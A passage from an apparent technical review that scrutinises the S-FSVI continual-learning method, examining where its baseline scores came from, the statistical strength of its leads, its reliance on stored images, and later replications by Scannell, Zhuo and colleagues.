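S-FSVI's lead over FROMP in forward transfer is less certain. Rudner and colleagues call it significant and report FROMP's score as 6.1 ± 0.3, where 0.3 is the standard error. Pan and colleagues had reported 6.1 ± 0.7. Their 0.7 is about √5 times 0.3, and dividing by √5 converts a standard deviation over five runs into a standard error. Pan and colleagues do not say whether 0.7 is a standard deviation or a standard error, but they describe the error bars on their MNIST scores as standard errors. If 0.7 is also a standard error, the lead of 1.2 points is only about 1.6 standard errors, too little to rule out chance.

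### Where the baseline scores came from

Rudner and colleagues wanted to compare S-FSVI with the strongest baselines available, so they took most of the scores directly from earlier papers. This avoided the risk of re-running competing methods carelessly, but it left gaps in the table. Only S-FSVI has a score on all six benchmarks, and of the other methods listed, only EWC and FRCL have one on Omniglot. The comparison also depends on how well the original experiments were done.

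The 63.1% for EWC on multi-head split MNIST in the S-FSVI table is the clearest failure. It comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran EWC as a baseline for VCL. It is some 24 to 30 points lower than the scores two other studies reported for networks with no protection against forgetting. Van de Ven and Tolias got 87.2% from such a network and 98.6% from EWC. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, got 93.5% and 97.7%, using the same optimiser for both.

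The most likely cause of EWC's low score is λ, the strength of the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues searched for a good value and found that one close to 1 worked well, but van de Ven and Tolias needed values far outside the usual range. They had made the same mistake in their earlier paper, *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018), where EWC barely beat the unprotected network. They added in a footnote that an extremely large λ would have brought it level with SI. Their networks were somewhat larger than the ones used for the S-FSVI table (400 units per layer against 256), so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, with EWC at 98.6%, S-FSVI's lead on this benchmark shrinks from 36 points to about one.

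Multi-head split MNIST is also nearly saturated, so although it can reveal a badly tuned method, it can hardly distinguish between good ones. Learning without forgetting scored 99.57% in the tests of van de Ven and Tolias. This older method stores no old images and keeps the new network's predictions on the current task's images close to those of the old network. S-FSVI scored 99.54%, or 99.76% with a larger network, and joint training on all the tasks reached 99.66%.

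VCL can also score higher than it did in this comparison. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* had raised its accuracy in 2019, mainly by training for much longer and starting each task from small random weights with small variances. On multi-head split MNIST this changed little, giving 98.5% without a coreset and 98.2% with one. On permuted MNIST, VCL with a coreset rose from 93% to 94.6%, which cuts S-FSVI's lead from 2.8 points to 1.2. Kapoor and colleagues reached 95.4% with networks of the same size, 0.3 points behind S-FSVI. However, VCL needed 800 passes through the data to reach 94.6%, whereas S-FSVI trained for ten.

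The table also leaves out at least one strong weight-space method. The 2019 paper on VCL lists a score of about 96% on permuted MNIST, read off a graph, for a Laplace method that keeps some of the interactions between weights that EWC discards. This method stores no images, and it was tested with the same network size and number of tasks as S-FSVI. S-FSVI's score of 95.76% is no better, so Rudner and colleagues' claim that it beat all existing neural-network methods on these benchmarks is too strong for permuted MNIST. They cite the Laplace method among related work but do not compare S-FSVI against it.

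The baselines are hardest to trace on single-head split MNIST, where S-FSVI's lead looks largest. Nguyen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues tested split MNIST only with separate heads, so the 32.11% for VCL and the 35.29% for FROMP must come from later runs. Kapoor and colleagues ran the improved VCL with coresets on the single-head version and scored between 71.9% and 81.9%, depending on the size of the network and the coreset. Kessler and colleagues' figure of 53.0% falls between those scores and the 32.11%. The S-FSVI table gives VAR-GP 90.57%, the same figure that Kapoor and colleagues list beside their higher VCL scores. Measured against those scores, S-FSVI leads VCL by 11 to 21 points rather than 61. That is still a large margin, and much better evidence for the method than any of the multi-head MNIST results.

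The comparison also leaves out replay, because Rudner and colleagues only included methods that, like theirs, centre on a new training objective. Hsu and colleagues filled half of every training batch with stored images and their labels, and scored 90.8% on single-head split MNIST with about 1,100 stored images. When they compressed the pixels to fit 4,400 images into the same memory, accuracy rose to 95.6%. S-FSVI scored 92.87% with a coreset size of 200, but the appendix doesn't say whether this is the total or the number per task, which would make 1,000 images overall. If it is the total, S-FSVI did slightly better than replay with less than a fifth of the images. If it is per task, the two methods were roughly level for a similar amount of storage. The networks and the length of training also differed, which makes the comparison less certain.

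### The Omniglot lead

Sequential Omniglot is the longest test. Rudner and colleagues could not reproduce FRCL's published score of 81.47% there using the FRCL authors' code, but they still compared S-FSVI with that score. This favored FRCL if their own runs scored lower. Yee Whye Teh is an author of both the S-FSVI and FRCL papers.

They describe S-FSVI's lead over all the baselines, including FRCL, as statistically significant. The lead over FRCL is 1.82 points. Each average covers five random orders of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for S-FSVI and 1.6 for FRCL. The standard error of the difference is therefore

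$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2}{5}+\frac{1.6^2}{5}}\approx 0.89,$$

and t is 1.82/0.89, or about 2.0. Welch's test, which allows for unequal variances, turns this into a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 points. A one-sided test would give about 0.04, and a paired test might be more sensitive if both methods had used the same five orders, but that would need the individual scores. On the published figures, S-FSVI probably beats FRCL on Omniglot, but five runs each are too few to settle it.

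S-FSVI's lead over the weight-space methods is far larger. The best of them, an extension of EWC called Progress & Compress, scored 70.3%, 13 points below S-FSVI. Titsias and colleagues also report a ceiling that the S-FSVI paper omits. Training a separate network for each of the 50 alphabets gave 88.3%, five points above S-FSVI.

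## Dependence on stored examples and an independent test

Every S-FSVI score in the 2022 comparison relied on images stored from earlier tasks. Rudner and colleagues also ran the method with one stored image per class and with none. Without stored images, they drew the 40 context points from the current task's training images, so the penalty kept the new network's outputs on those images close to the old network's.

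### Fewer stored images, or none

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, after the last task. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Benchmark | S-FSVI, full coreset | S-FSVI, one image per class | S-FSVI, no coreset | VCL, no coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, multi-head | 99.54 | – | 99.62 | 97.0 |
| Split Fashion MNIST, multi-head | 99.19 | – | 99.54 | 89.6 |
| Permuted MNIST, single-head | 95.76 | 89.59 | 84.06 | 87.5 |
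| Split MNIST, single-head | 92.87 | 51.44 | 20.15 | 17.7 |

On the two multi-head benchmarks, S-FSVI did not need stored images. Its accuracy on Fashion MNIST was slightly higher without them, but those runs also began with a much wider prior (a variance of 100 rather than 0.001), which may explain the difference. On single-head split MNIST, its accuracy without stored images was only 20.15%, about the same as that of a network with no protection against forgetting. Storing one image per class raised this to 51.44%. If that network was near 99% on the last pair of digits, it averaged about 40% on the other four pairs.

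The task label explains the difference. In the multi-head test, the second task trains a new output layer for 2 against 3, and fitting its labels does not require changing the layer for 0 against 1. Only changes in the shared hidden layers can damage the old predictions, and keeping the old layer's scores steady on images of 2s and 3s limits those changes. Learning without Forgetting works in much the same way and scored about the same. At test time, the task label also narrows the choice to two digits, so the scores can change considerably before the answer does.

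With a single output layer, the score for 0 competes with the score for 3. Every image in the second task is a 2 or a 3, so training lowers the scores for 0 and 1 on all images. On a stored image of a 0, that drop would increase the penalty. Images from the current task can't show the damage, because low scores for 0 and 1 are correct for them.

Permuted MNIST is an intermediate case. It has one output layer, but every task contains all ten digits, so training does not suppress the output for any digit. The tasks differ only in how the pixels are shuffled, and matching the old network on newly shuffled images does little to protect its predictions on the old ones. Without stored images, S-FSVI did worse here than VCL, whose penalty acts on the weights and therefore gives some protection on old images without storing them.

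### Which images, and how many

For S-FSVI, the choice of stored images seems to matter much less than storing some. Rudner and colleagues tried choosing images at random, favouring those on which the network was uncertain, and favouring those on which its predictions had moved furthest from the prior. No method was consistently best. By contrast, FROMP lost 25 points on split CIFAR when it stored ten random images per task instead of selected ones. S-FSVI's published score on Omniglot comes from a coreset that favoured images on which the network was uncertain, so that score is not evidence for random choice.

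Rudner and colleagues also claim that S-FSVI depends less than related methods on a set of representative examples. Their multi-head results support this. For single-head tests, they point to two results in which S-FSVI used one image per class. It beat EWC and SI on permuted MNIST, but those methods store no images. It also beat VCL and FROMP on split MNIST, although those methods had 40 images per task. The second comparison uses a score of 35.29% for FROMP, which is much too low.

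In *Function-Space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024) ran FROMP's public code on the same benchmark. FROMP scored 75.2% with 40 random images per task and 89.5% with 200. Its score with 40 is about 24 points higher than S-FSVI's with one image per class. With full coresets, S-FSVI's lead over FROMP shrinks from 57.6 points to 3.3.

The same experiments provide evidence on whether the 2022 coreset size of 200 was a total or a number per task, but they don't settle it. Scannell and colleagues list 92.87% for S-FSVI and 32.11% for VCL under 200 images per task. They probably took these scores from the 2022 paper, since the error bars are identical. With 40 images per task, VCL scored only 22.3%, which suggests that the 2022 runs stored 200 per task. In that case, S-FSVI would have no clear lead over replay. But Rudner and colleagues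 mention 40 images per task for VCL and FROMP, which implies a total of 200.

Scannell and colleagues also ran the original S-FSVI code with 40 images per task and got 84.5% accuracy. They trained for 10 passes through each task's data, compared with 80 in the 2022 paper, so the smaller coreset is not the only cause of the drop from 92.87%.

Their own method, sparse function-space representation (SFR), trains an ordinary network with one value per weight and adds the penalty

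$$\frac{\tau}{2M}\sum_{s<t} d_s^{\top} B_s\, d_s,$$

where d_s lists how far the outputs on the M stored images of task s have moved since the end of that task. SFR computes the matrix B_s from all the training images of task s, so it keeps some information about images that the learner deletes. As a check, Scannell and colleagues replaced B_s with the identity matrix, which leaves a plain sum of squared changes.

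| Single-head benchmark | S-FSVI | Plain squared penalty | SFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 40 images per task | 84.5 | 87.5 | 89.2 |
| Split MNIST, 200 per task | 92.9 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| Split Fashion MNIST, 200 per task | 77.5 | 81.2 | 82.0 |
| Permuted MNIST, 200 per task | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.6 |

The plain penalty uses no variances, yet it beat S-FSVI in three of the four tests. This counts against the view that S-FSVI works because of its trained variances. One possible reason is that the plain penalty compares each stored image with the network as it was at the end of that image's own task, whereas S-FSVI compares it with the most recent network, so small errors can add up. S-FSVI may also have been at a disadvantage on Fashion MNIST, because Scannell and colleagues trained it for 60 passes, the number Rudner and colleagues had used for the easier multi-head version.

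### Matching old predictions or refitting old labels

S-FSVI uses a stored image of a 0 to keep the new network's scores close to the old network's. A learner could instead keep the label too and train on the image again. Zhuo, Hao and Kuruoğlu (2025), in *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation*, compared the two approaches. They call the 2022 approach prior-focused, because the distribution fitted on one task becomes the prior for the next. In the other approach, which they call likelihood-focused, the prior stays fixed at its starting point q_0 and the objective is

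$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\left[\log p(D_t\mid\theta)+\sum_{i<t}\log p(C_i\mid\theta)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q_t(f)\,\|\,q_0(f)\right),$$

where C_i contains the stored images and labels of task i. The KL divergence compares outputs on random noise, as S-FSVI does during its first task. Stored images make up half of every training batch, so this is essentially ordinary replay with a distribution over the weights.

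The likelihood-focused objective can correct the old network's mistakes on stored images, whereas the prior-focused penalty preserves those mistakes. The old network's scores contain information that a label lacks, such as which other digits scored nearly as high. But unlike a fixed prior, they also contain the errors of every earlier approximation.

### A re-implementation that fell short

Zhuo and colleagues wrote their own version of S-FSVI and tested it only with a single output layer, because they consider task labels unlikely to be available in practice. They stored 256 randomly chosen images per task. In one set of experiments, they trained the whole network. In the other, they first trained a network on a related dataset, such as handwritten letters for the MNIST tests, then froze everything except the last layer. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and HAM10000, a collection of skin-condition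 photographs that they split into eight classes.

The table gives final average accuracy, in per cent, when the network must choose among all classes. "Prior" and "likelihood" stand for the two ways of using the stored images. The prior-focused VCL in these tests stores no images.

| Test | S-FSVI, prior | S-FSVI, likelihood | VCL, prior | VCL, likelihood | Plain replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
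| Split MNIST, whole network | 41.1 | 92.3 | 10.2 | 43.6 | 90.5 |
| Split MNIST, last layer | 88.8 | 91.4 | 25.2 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Split CIFAR-10, whole network | 18.7 | 45.5 | 10.0 | 20.3 | 43.9 |
| Split CIFAR-10, last layer | 52.6 | 66.1 | 19.0 | 64.3 | 62.6 |
| Skin conditions, whole network | 17.0 | 38.0 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 49.7 |
| Skin conditions, last layer | 39.3 | 38.1 | 22.6 | 47.0 | 54.5 |

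(The whole-network MNIST figures are for a fully connected network.)

The first score matters most for the 2022 paper because it comes from the same method on the same benchmark, again with two hidden layers of 256 units. Zhuo and colleagues obtained 41.1%, where Rudner and colleagues had reported 92.87%, and they state that they could not reproduce the published result. With a convolutional network, the score was lower still, at 29.8%.

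Zhuo and colleagues did not replicate the 2022 experiment exactly. They trained for 20 passes per task instead of 80, with batches of 64 images instead of 128. They also changed the learning-rate schedule and the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit). Their starting prior was a standard Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for every weight instead of the tuned value of 0.001.

Short training and a small coreset probably don't explain the gap, because Scannell and colleagues got 84.5% from the original code with half as many passes and less than a sixth of the stored images. The wide prior is a more likely cause. A distribution that stays wide weakens the penalty on changed predictions and makes the linear approximation less accurate. When only the last layer is trained, the model is linear in its roughly 650 trainable weights, so the approximation is exact. In that setting,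 the prior-focused version reached 88.8% with the same prior. But Zhuo and colleagues report no run with the smaller variance, so a difference in the code could still explain the gap.

The advantage of refitting labels does not depend entirely on that one failure. When only the last layer was trained, the likelihood-focused version still led the prior-focused version by 13.5 points on CIFAR-10. Zhuo and colleagues tried 14 combinations of dataset and network, including milder tests such as telling even digits from odd, and the likelihood-focused version did better in 12.

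### What the function-space penalty adds

Counting both ways of using the stored images, the function-space method S-FSVI scored higher than its weight-space counterpart, VCL, in 24 of 28 comparisons and tied in one. But many of these wins mean little because VCL barely learned. Its 10.2% on split MNIST is about what guessing would give, and a network with no protection against forgetting scored 19.9%. Even when VCL trained on the stored images again, it reached only 43.6%, against 90.5% for plain replay. When the methods were applied to the last layer alone, where VCL had far fewer weights to fit, their likelihood-focused versions won three tests each.

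Plain replay is therefore a harder baseline to beat. Likelihood-focused S-FSVI scored higher in 10 of the 14 combinations, but nine of those leads were under two points, and Zhuo and colleagues give no error bars. On the eight skin conditions, replay scored 11.7 and 16.4 points higher. Likelihood-focused S-FSVI's high scores seem to come mostly from training on the stored labels, and the penalty seems to add little.

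Zhuo and colleagues proposed replacing the single Gaussian over the weights with a mixture of three, because the posterior of a neural network usually has many separate peaks and a single Gaussian can fit only one. Each component has its own means, variances and linear approximation. The KL divergence between two mixtures has no closed-form formula, so they minimise an upper bound, which adds the divergence between the mixing proportions to a weighted average of the divergences between matching components.

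In the likelihood-focused version, the mixture changed accuracy by less than one point on every MNIST and CIFAR test, but raised it by 2.6 to 12.3 points on the skin images. The prior-focused version still did poorly on split MNIST, scoring 40.3% with the mixture and 41.1% without it, so its low accuracy was evidently not due to a lack of flexibility in the distribution over the weights.

### Larger networks

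Neither Scannell and colleagues nor Zhuo and colleagues trained S-FSVI end to end on a large network. Scannell and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers in their continual learning tests. Zhuo and colleagues trained up to six layers, and had to halve the batch size for convolutional networks because the function-space penalty takes so much memory. Their deepest network had 18 layers, but they froze 17 of them.

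Variational continual learning itself has moved to somewhat larger models. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2024) tested it on AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012. Gal also co-wrote the S-FSVI paper. The 2024 method stays in weight space and uses both stored data and earlier weight distributions. Its simplest form looks two steps back, fitting the new task's data at full weight and stored data from the previous task at half weight. It then penalises the average KL divergence from the last two weight distributions, so that one poor approximation does less harm.

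A version of this method that gives recent distributions more weight scored 71% after ten tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, while VCL scored 66%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, they scored 56% and 51%. Melo and colleagues compared the method with VCL and two of VCL's weight-space descendants, but not with S-FSVI.
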